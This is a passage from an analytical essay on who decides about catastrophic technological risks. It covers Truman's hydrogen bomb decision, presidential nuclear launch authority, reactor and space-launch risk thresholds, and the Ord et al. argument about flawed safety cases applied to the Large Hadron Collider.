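Both sides claimed that survival was at stake. Supporters of the Super wanted to protect the United States, while most of the advisers described a threat to "the future of the human race". Theorists call securitisation on this scale macrosecuritisation. The advisers did not use their claim to ask for emergency powers, and their case shows that someone who believes a technology threatens everyone does not have to favour secrecy about it. They recommended declassifying enough for the president to explain the choice in public, but not how the bomb would be ignited or the role of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen.

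### How the choice reached Truman

In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a November 1949 memorandum to President Truman, the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission said they felt bound to leave the decision to him because the weapon's destructive power and implications were so great. Ordinarily, the commission would have made the decision itself after consulting the Defense Department. The commissioners also said that their role had to go beyond that of experts on cost and feasibility, because the choice depended on military, diplomatic and psychological questions that nobody could measure.

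They were in a hurry because of Congress. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme for Congress, had visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and come back enthusiastic. The Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, planned a special closed meeting within weeks. The commissioners wrote that several scientists had "become missionaries for the project".

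The commissioners disagreed about whether to develop the Super. David Lilienthal, the chairman, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing it at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed and the Defense Department agreed, to go ahead with the Super. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Smyth thought that the Soviet test had made the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, out of date, and that refusing to build the Super was the better starting point for new talks. He added that a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

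Truman then gave the question to a special committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. The full committee met only twice. None of its members was a nuclear physicist, and Lilienthal already opposed the weapon. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs pressed the military case for it. The committee recommended that the government find out whether the bomb was feasible and review its wider strategy at the same time. Lilienthal signed the recommendation and saved his objections for the meeting with the president.

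That meeting took place on 31 January 1950 and lasted about seven minutes. A State Department aide recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said there was no choice. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that Truman cut short his objections, complaining that after a senator talked about the bomb in public, Congress and the country had become so excited that he had no real alternative.

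The senator was Edwin Johnson of Colorado, who had mentioned the project on television on 1 November, and newspapers picked up the story later that month. He sat on the Joint Committee, whose 18 members were nearly the only people in the 531-member Congress with official access to the debate. Most other legislators knew only what they read in the newspapers. McMahon had ordered a staff study of the hydrogen bomb and international control that autumn, according to the foreword of a report by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950). Truman announced his decision the same day in a short statement, which said he had directed the commission to "continue" its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The statement gave little hint that the commission's majority and all its scientific advisers present had recommended against a crash programme. In March he approved a more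 urgent programme without announcing it.

| Actor | Powers it used | What it did with them |
|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Estimating; advising on the definition and the tolerable level | Gave the odds of success, and described the bomb as a danger to mankind |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Defining, estimating | Passed up its usual power to approve, with divided advice |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Defining | Described a Soviet lead as the main danger |
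| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Defining, some review | Pushed for the project behind closed doors |
| Special committee | Defining the options | Reduced the question to whether to explore feasibility |
| Truman | Setting the tolerable level, approving; could have stopped it | Went ahead |
| Public and the rest of Congress | None before the decision | Heard the result |

This was a securitised process, though not quite as the Copenhagen theory describes. The threat was the Soviet Union, the referent object was the United States, and the audience that mattered was Truman himself and a few legislators who needed little persuading. But Truman broke no law. Congress had established the secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and by 1949 keeping it was office routine, as the Paris School would expect.

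### What speed and secrecy achieved

Truman decided three months after the advisers reported, while Cambridge took eight months to agree on rules for laboratories. The United States exploded its first large thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, well within the five years the advisers had estimated. The government also funded the work on a scale that few open processes would have approved so quickly. It built reactors at Savannah River, partly to make tritium, and opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore.

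It is less clear how much the quick decision contributed. Seven months after the announcement, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still left open whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible, and reported that a shortage of staff had severely limited the theoretical work. The breakthrough was a new design by Teller and Stanislaw Ulam in early 1951. Because nobody knew how to build the weapon when Truman committed the country to it, a few more months of argument would probably have delayed it little, though the order may have kept people working on the problem until they solved it.

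Later accounts give mixed support to Truman's belief that the Soviet threat was urgent. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design his country's hydrogen bomb, wrote that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did and would have seen restraint as a trick or a weakness. His testimony is strong evidence against the hope that Moscow would have followed an American example, but it weakens the advisers' military argument less. The American physicist Herbert York, who had run the Livermore laboratory, concluded that the United States could have waited for signs of a Soviet test and caught up without serious danger. The Soviets tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in 1953 and a full thermonuclear bomb in 1955. Those dates make York's view seem plausible, but nobody could have known them in January 1950.

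The case for secrecy is strong for the hydrogen bomb's design but weak for the decision whether to build it. The commissioners told Truman that the general principles were already so well known that discussing them openly would give nothing away. They expected public debate to be useful if the president first supplied the facts. Secrecy also worked poorly against the Soviet Union, its main target. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on early ideas for the bomb at Los Alamos, had been passing information to Soviet intelligence for years, and he confessed the week of Truman's decision.

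More openness might not have changed the outcome. If Lilienthal's diary is accurate, the one leak made it harder for Truman to reject the superbomb. The public had heard that such a bomb was possible, but not why the best-informed physicists thought building it would be a mistake. It is hard to know how people would have reacted if they had also heard the physicists' reasons.

Excluding dissent did more harm later. In 1954 the government held a security hearing on Oppenheimer, and its counsel, Roger Robb, cross-examined him about his advice. In the transcript that Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed, Robb reads out the sentence saying that the bomb should never be produced and asks whether it meant opposing only a crash programme. Oppenheimer answers that it meant opposing the whole programme. He lost his clearance. The hearing also covered other matters, including his past associations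 with Communists, but any later adviser could see that frank advice given in confidence might be used as evidence against them.

Review came very late. The government declassified nearly all of the advisers' report only in 1974, 25 years after they wrote it and long after both sides had built thousands of the weapons. Smyth's warning about reversal turned out to be right. A government that has held back can change its mind within a day, but one that has built a bomb has factories and a rival's response to undo. Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) connects the Copenhagen School's worry about escalating emergency responses with the "security dilemma", in which one state arms for its own safety, others cannot tell whether it means to attack, and their precautions leave everyone less safe. The commissioners had foreseen something similar when they warned that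 two Super programmes would intensify the arms race "in a new way".

### One person's authority to launch

The American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a way to hold the military back.

Truman did not give the detailed order to bomb Hiroshima. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to a directive that the secretary of war and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later described Truman's part as "noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people.

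The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved US atomic bombs into civilian custody. When the military asked for them in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The weapons had no locks then, so anyone who held one could set it off. In September the National Security Council adopted a policy paper, NSC-30, that left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president.

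From the Korean War onwards, presidents also defended the power because they wanted to stay free to use the bomb. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked Truman for a written promise of consultation. Truman said only that he hoped the bomb would never be needed and that he wanted to keep Attlee informed. President Eisenhower later agreed to joint decisions with Britain, but the agreement made consultation depend on circumstances at the time. Then long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack to minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* attributes today's emphasis on speed to the Cold War fear of sudden annihilation by the Soviet Union. President Kennedy saw no logical reason for the arrangement and said of the president in 1962 that "history had given him this power."

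The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, describes how a nuclear launch would work today. If sensors detected an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary and military leaders, who would explain the options. The president would choose from prepared war plans in a case carried by an aide who is always nearby, prove his identity with a code from a card and send the order to the military, which would carry it out. A missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine perhaps half that, so some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

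Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a US president's decision to use nuclear weapons, though officers must refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to refusal. American policy also rules out leaving the decision to artificial intelligence. Dumbacher, who helped negotiate the point, notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping expressed the same position in 2024.

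The emergency that justifies this system is an incoming attack, but the rules also let the president strike first, when there may be days to consult. Even after a warning of attack, a president may wait to see whether it is genuine because, as Dumbacher points out, American forces could absorb a strike and still retaliate. Defenders reply that the option to launch promptly strengthens deterrence and that nothing forces a president to use it. Allies without nuclear weapons also want the United States to keep threatening a nuclear response to extreme non-nuclear attacks. These arguments support keeping the options, but give little reason for one person to choose among them when there is time to involve others.

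### Attempts to share the decision

Most of the current proposals apply only to first use. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, introduced in both chambers in 2025, would forbid spending federal money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes the bill's definition of a first strike as one made before the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. Read strictly, that might also rule out launching while enemy missiles were still in the air, a larger change than the bill's title suggests. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025 would require certification by other officials in some situations. Two other bills would make it US policy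 never to use nuclear weapons first. The mildest proposal, H.R. 8902, would only require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order in an undeclared war.

The war with Iran brought the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons back into the news. On 7 April 2026 President Trump wrote online that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both served on Bill Clinton's national security staff, responded in the Los Angeles Times with *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026). They want presidents to consult senior cabinet members and congressional leaders whenever possible. They also want a law requiring consultation with congressional leaders before any first use, except in a declared war or when a nuclear attack is truly imminent. Slovic and McDermott argue in *Why Congress and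 senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the president has many psychological traits that could lead him to use nuclear weapons unwisely. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, and the president's supporters will reject it. But the case for a second decision-maker does not depend on it, because every future president will inherit the power and voters cannot know in advance how any of them will behave in a crisis.

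None of these bills looks close to passing. Dumbacher reports that few legislators have signed on, although 61 per cent of Americans in one poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* notes that it is legally unsettled whether Congress can limit the president's launch power at all. Congress has struggled to limit the president's power even in conventional war. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Senate failed in 2026 to pass a procedural resolution challenging Trump's war powers in Iran. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans* reported that in late November two senators were still asking the Pentagon for a classified briefing on its review of nuclear policy.

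Desecuritisation returns an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining. The Copenhagen School generally prefers it because its members regard security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal" politics, in the words of E-International Relations. Lene Hansen distinguishes four ways an issue can be desecuritised. Rivals may stabilise their conflict so that war no longer seems imminent, as the superpowers did during the détente of the 1970s. A different threat may replace the old one, the parties may resolve the underlying dispute, or people may stop talking about the issue.

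After the Cold War, public fear of a sudden nuclear attack faded, but an aide still followed the president with the case used to order a nuclear strike, and officers still practised carrying out that order. A law requiring Congress to vote on the first use of nuclear weapons would take part of the president's launch authority out of the emergency system, even if leaders still described their enemies as threats to survival.

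## Technocratic decisions, where experts measure risk against a threshold

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, but which official approves the launch of a spacecraft carrying plutonium depends partly on the calculated chance that an accident would give somebody a large dose of radiation. A technocratic process of this kind needs an estimate of the risk and a standard to compare it with. Experts normally supply the estimate, but it is often much less clear who chose the standard, or why.

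### Assessing a risk and managing it

In the 1970s, American agencies were deciding which possible carcinogens to restrict, and critics accused them of adjusting the science to fit decisions they had already made. Some wanted a separate scientific body to make all the risk estimates. Congress asked for a study, and in 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, an independent body that advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*.

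The committee distinguished risk assessment, which describes the harm a hazard may do, from risk management, which chooses a response. Assessment has four steps. If a solvent leaks into a city's drinking water, for example, analysts ask whether it can cause cancer, how the chance of cancer rises with the dose, and how much of it people are drinking, and then they combine the answers. If a lifetime of drinking the water gives one person in 100,000 a cancer they would not otherwise have had, and two million people drink it, the analysts should expect about 20 extra cases.

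Two officials could accept those figures and still disagree about whether 20 cases are too many. One might argue that the money for a filtering plant would save more lives in a hospital, while the other might object that the residents never agreed to drink solvent. More toxicology research would not settle their disagreement, because setting a tolerable level is a value judgement about how much weight to give to a life, a benefit or a lack of consent.

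The committee recognised that risk assessment also involves some policy choices. Much of the evidence on cancer comes from animals given high doses, so analysts have to extend the dose-response curve down to the low doses people are exposed to. Several curves may fit the animal data equally well but imply very different risks for humans, so picking the most cautious one is partly a policy choice, as were the pessimistic assumptions in the ignition calculation. The committee wanted agencies to write guidelines for such choices in advance and to keep assessment and management distinct in their reasoning. But it advised against moving the assessors to a separate institution, because assessors and managers need to discuss what to study.

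### How safe is safe enough?

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, tried to infer the tolerable level of risk from how people behave. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in *Science* in 1969, he assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as flying, skiing and using electricity, put a money value on their benefits, and compared the two.

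Starr concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. The risk they accept also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He suggested that the death rate from disease serves as a rough yardstick for judging other dangers.

Behaviour shows which risks people put up with, but they might not accept those risks if they knew about them and had an alternative. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly, and many thought the existing risks of common activities were too high. Starr's method is also of little use for a new technology that might cause a catastrophe, because people have not yet had time to show what they will tolerate.

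Starr used his approach to propose numerical risk levels for nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote his upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, and his design target of 10⁻⁸. The quotation equates the target with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but the correct figure for 10⁻⁸ is 0.01.

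According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and he regarded decision-making by experts as a mark of autocracy. They also credit him with an early form of the distinction between individual risk, now usually defined as the yearly chance that one person dies, and societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once.

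### One-tenth of one per cent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, published its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. It said that living near a nuclear plant should not add significantly to a person's risk. It defined "significantly" with a numerical threshold. For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the combined risk of dying from all other accidents that Americans generally face.

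In the 1980s accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year. The limit is a thousandth of that:

0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005

This is one in two million per person per year. If 2,000 people lived within a mile of a plant that just met the goal, reactor accidents would kill one of them every thousand years on average. A second goal applied the same 0.1 per cent to cancer, averaged over people within ten miles. Cancer killed about 2 in every 1,000 Americans a year, so the limit was about 2 in a million a year.

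Reactor physics does not determine whether the fraction should be a thousandth or a hundredth. It is also not obvious that other accidents are the right comparison, since a country with more dangerous roads would then allow more dangerous reactors. Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, made these choices after public workshops, a comment period and a trial of the draft goals. The public could comment, but no legislature voted on the number, so Khlaaf and Myers West's description of American safety thresholds as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation is generous in this case. The commission treated the goals as a guide for its own rules and decisions, not as a test that every plant had to pass.

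The early-death goal limits the average risk to an individual, regardless of how many people an accident could kill. A reactor with a one-in-two-million yearly chance of killing everyone within a mile would just meet the goal, whether 200 people lived there or 200,000. The commission did have a general aim for risk to society as a whole, but its numbers measured the average risk to a person. Applied to a technology that might kill all eight billion people on Earth, the same limit would permit a one-in-two-million yearly chance of extinction, or 4,000 expected deaths a year. The commissioners never meant their goal for such a case, but anyone borrowing a threshold for an existential risk, as some proposals for AI do, has to check what the original number measured.

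### When the estimate determines who approves

Some spacecraft draw heat or electricity from decaying plutonium, and others may soon carry fission reactors. An accident during launch or re-entry could scatter radioactive material. The harm would fall far short of a catastrophe in the sense used here, but the American rules for these launches are unusually explicit about how riskier launches should require approval from more senior officials. President Trump set out these rules in National Security Presidential Memorandum 20, *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019).

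The memorandum sorts launches into three tiers, partly by the chance that an accident would give any member of the public a large radiation dose, measured in rem. Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

| Tier | What puts a launch in it | Who approves a government launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times the A2 value, an international transport limit that varies by substance | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
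| II | More material than that; or a reactor using low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent uranium-235); or a Tier I quantity with at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose of 5 to 25 rem | Head of the sponsoring agency, after considering an outside review |
| III | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem; or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | The president; for most civilian missions, the director of the White House science office may approve instead |

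The secretary of transportation licenses commercial launches in every tier. Defence and intelligence agencies send Tier III requests to the president through the national security adviser. The science director cannot approve these requests.

Under separate safety guidelines, planners should keep the chance of a dose between 25 millirem and 5 rem to at most 1 in 100, the chance of 5 to 25 rem to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a higher dose to 1 in 100,000. Officials "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" that these limits are met, so a launch that exceeds one is not automatically forbidden.

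A sixfold change in a risk estimate can change who decides whether to approve a NASA mission. A mission with a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem meets the guideline, which allows 10 in 1,000,000. But it passes the Tier III trigger, so the decision goes to the White House. If the estimate were 0.5 in 1,000,000, and the mission used low-enriched fuel or none, the head of NASA could approve it.

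The sponsoring agency is responsible for that estimate. In Tiers II and III, a board drawn from up to seven agencies reviews the safety analysis for gaps, but it has no duty to repeat the analysis or do its own. An agency head can also limit members' participation in a review to protect national security. The board does not have to review government launches that stay in Tier I, so an optimistic estimate could let a mission avoid review by the people most likely to question that estimate. The tests based on the quantity and type of fuel reduce this danger because they don't require anyone to calculate a probability.

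CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* described the 2019 memorandum as restructuring how the government regulates and approves space nuclear systems. The 1977 directive that the memorandum amended had required White House approval for missions with large plutonium generators. The sponsoring agency now approves most of these missions unless the calculated risk is high.

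No later order appears to have changed the tiers. A White House directive of December 2020 on nuclear power in space cites the 2019 memorandum for the launch process. In April 2026 the White House (2026) asked agencies to find efficiencies in safety analysis and launch approval, such as by accepting one another's analyses. The White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), issued in August, overrides earlier memoranda where they conflict with it but does not mention nuclear systems. The Office of Space Commerce's *U.S. Space Policies* still listed the 2019 memorandum after the August policy was issued.

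The tiers will soon matter more, because NASA plans two nuclear launches for 2028. Dragonfly, a rotorcraft bound for Saturn's moon Titan, will carry a plutonium generator that alone should exceed the Tier I limit about twentyfold. Space Reactor-1 Freedom will carry a fission reactor, so its tier will depend on the fuel's enrichment as well as the calculated risk.

### Corry's idea of riskification

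The launch rules treat an accident as something to estimate and prevent, with no enemy involved. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, the international relations scholar Olaf Corry (2012) calls this way of presenting danger "riskification". He argues that it has its own logic, disagreeing with colleagues who treated talk of risk as a milder or more permanent kind of securitisation. Securitisation identifies a direct cause of harm and calls for defence against it, while riskification focuses on the conditions that make harm possible and favours precaution and long-term governance.

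*Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) quotes his definition of it as "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". A threat has an identifiable source and seems close in time, whereas a risk may come from many sources at an uncertain date, and there may be nobody to deter. The response to a risk is therefore a long-term programme to make whatever needs protection less vulnerable and better governed.

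People can describe nuclear war in either way. If they are worried about a rival's missiles, they will probably want more missiles of their own or better defences. If they are worried that a faulty sensor will cause a mistaken launch, they are more likely to want better warning systems and more time to decide, on both sides. Corry's main example was climate change, which involves no enemy.

A drawback of long-term governance is that a precautionary programme has no natural end, because the conditions for harm may never disappear. An emergency, by contrast, can end when the enemy gives up. Riskification and securitisation are also not always easy to separate. Morsut and Engen cite COVID-19 lockdowns as an example of riskification, because authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. But many governments imposed lockdowns under emergency powers, which looks more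 like securitisation.

Riskification is a way of framing danger and does not specify who decides. Morsut and Engen point out that Corry does not identify any "riskifying actors". An elected council passed the Cambridge ordinance of 1977, which fits Corry's description of riskification well because its rules dealt with the conditions under which a microbe might escape and do harm. Experts can also frame a danger as a threat, as the scientists who pressed for a hydrogen bomb did after the Soviet test.

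### Questions that experiments cannot answer

Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the word "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. His main example, in a 1972 essay in the journal *Minerva*, was the effect of very low doses of radiation on heredity.

Experiments had shown that about 30 rem of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 0.15 rem should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. Weinberg calculated that researchers would need about eight billion mice to test this directly with 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million even for 60 per cent confidence.

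The experiment needs so many mice because mutations are rare and their number varies by chance between groups. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the dose would quadruple the number of mice. The question is clear and the experiment is physically possible, but nobody will ever do it. Regulators setting a limit for low doses must therefore assume something about the shape of the dose-response curve.

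The probability of a rare accident is also hard to measure. Weinberg suggested that measuring the chance of a serious reactor failure directly might require building a thousand reactors and running them for ten thousand years. Engineers instead list the ways a plant might fail and estimate the probability of each by combining the probabilities of its steps. They can test a valve thousands of times, but they can't use repeated tests to check that the list is complete.

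Weinberg concluded only that scientists should say where the science ends, and that beyond that point they have to share the argument with the public. The mouse example supports the first point well. It supports the second less well, because the public can't run an experiment on eight billion mice either. But it does show that choosing an assumption involves a judgement about how cautious to be, and experts have no obvious claim to make that judgement alone.

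### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Nobody can observe such small probabilities, so a decision-maker has to rely on the argument that produced them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008; journal version 2010) shows why this matters most for catastrophic risks. When a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but the argument might contain a mistake.

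Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term covers the case where the argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway, and the second covers the case where the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. Safety reports usually give only P(X|A).

Ord and colleagues suppose that the report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, while the case where it is flawed adds one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

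Changing one number at a time shows what matters:

| Report's estimate | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |

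A far more reassuring report makes almost no difference in the second row. The flaw hardly matters in the last row because the estimated risk was already large, which is also why the problem is mild in most ordinary regulation.

The chance that a safety analysis is flawed could still affect decisions under the space launch rules. An analysis might put the chance of a dose above 25 rem at one in ten million, well below the Tier III trigger of one in a million, at which the decision should go to the White House. But if the analysis has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed analysis might conceal a one in a hundred chance of such a dose, the overall chance is about one in 100,000, which is ten times the trigger.

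Error rates in other fields suggest that one in a thousand is not an absurdly pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw in a physicist's safety report. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions catch only some serious errors, though they also include fraud. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Neither group does the same work as a physicist writing a safety report, so these figures show little beyond that.

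An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed in its theory, because he didn't know about heat from radioactive decay. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. If each of the three parts has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 99.7 per cent chance of being right.

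An error in a moderate risk estimate may be as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it, but almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. Ord and colleagues address the worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that where no plausible mechanism exists, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. That seems right for pencils, but it leaves open how plausible a mechanism must be before the formula applies.

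They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million brings the overall risk to about one in ten million.

Additional safety arguments can lower the risk if they could not all fail for the same reason. If a second argument also has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and its flaws are independent of the first one's, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two teams that use the same theory get less benefit, even if they carefully check each other's calculations.

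### The Large Hadron Collider

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might produce a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or tip space into a lower energy state that would spread outwards at the speed of light. They also feared it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the atoms around them into more strangelets.

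The usual argument that colliders are safe is that cosmic rays, natural particles that often have more energy than any collider can provide, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists used a version of this argument to estimate the strangelet risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

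The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if collisions destroyed planets quite often, observers on the surviving planets would still see their own planet intact, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. This was more reassuring than the earlier answer, but nobody could have known that before they did the work, and by then the collider had been running for five years.

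CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had a group of physicists review the safety of its Large Hadron Collider before it started up in 2008. On black holes, the review relied on a study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. According to the study, several physical theories predict that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge. In that case, similar black holes produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, with no ill effect.

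The third argument assumes that the other two fail and that stable, neutral black holes exist. Under some theories with extra dimensions, they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will otherwise last. Under the rest, they would grow quickly, but cosmic rays would also have produced them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. The black holes would have destroyed these stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. Giddings and Mangano concluded that "there is no risk of any significance whatsoever from such black holes".

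Ord and colleagues praised this layered structure for making the case much stronger than any one of the arguments would be alone, but they did not think it settled the question. About 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, so if society would tolerate no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the chance of it destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low. The limit of 1,000 deaths was illustrative, and it left out future generations.

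*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have published no odds for a black hole disaster at the collider, though Mangano spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That figure can be the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall risk also includes the chance that the argument is wrong, and no one has ever had grounds to be certain enough about anything to accept a total that small.

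The safety case contains a better reply. A mistake in it would not alone make a dangerous black hole likely. The collider would still have to produce one, and that black hole would have to survive, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly, even though others like it had spared the dense stars. Suppose each of four such conditions had a one in 100 chance, independently of the others. The chance of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not A), would then be one in 100 million, and the expected deaths would fall from a possible 1,000 to less than 0.01. These figures are invented, like the ones they answer, and one error in basic physics might upset several of the conditions at once. But they show that the disagreement is about P(X|not A), which neither side has measured and only the collider itself could test.

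The astronomical evidence supports the physicists' verdict, but their procedure is easier to criticise. Physicists defined the danger, estimated it and judged the remaining risk negligible, and most of them belonged to the field that wanted the collider. Outside scientists who advise CERN's Council, which represents its member governments, endorsed the review. Ord and colleagues wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to examine the chance that the safety analysis was flawed and how many expected deaths would be acceptable, since particle theory can't determine the acceptable number. Opponents sued to stop the collider, but in 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the collider was safe.

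## How an issue passes from one process to another

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court because they wanted someone other than physicists to decide whether it was safe. The court found that it had no jurisdiction, so the decision stayed with the physicists. Before anyone estimates a risk or votes on it, someone has to choose which process will handle it, and few legal systems specify who. In practice, the choice often falls to whoever can act immediately using a power they already have. For example, a funder can stop paying, a city can refuse a permit, and a president can classify a document.

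### What moves an issue

After an accident, an issue can end up in any of these processes. After Three Mile Island, American reactor safety stayed with the commission that Congress had put in charge of it, and the commission set numerical safety goals. After Fukushima, Italians voted on nuclear power because campaigners had already started the process for a referendum.

When scientists disclose a danger, who takes up the issue depends largely on whom they tell. Paul Berg and his colleagues wrote to other scientists about recombinant DNA, and the question went to a conference of molecular biologists at Asilomar. The issue reached the city council after dissenting scientists at Harvard told a councillor. A security claim usually moves a decision to national leaders and out of public view, but only if a leader takes up the claim. Lawsuits move fewer decisions than one might expect, because courts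 often rule on who had authority to decide and not on the danger itself.

A new government can change which process handles an issue even when the risk has not changed. Legislatures can delegate a decision to an agency in advance, usually with some standard to apply. Agencies sometimes hand a decision back, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it left the decision on the hydrogen bomb to Truman.

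Since 2011, nearly all of these have affected American oversight of research that could make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research.

### The votes on two influenza papers

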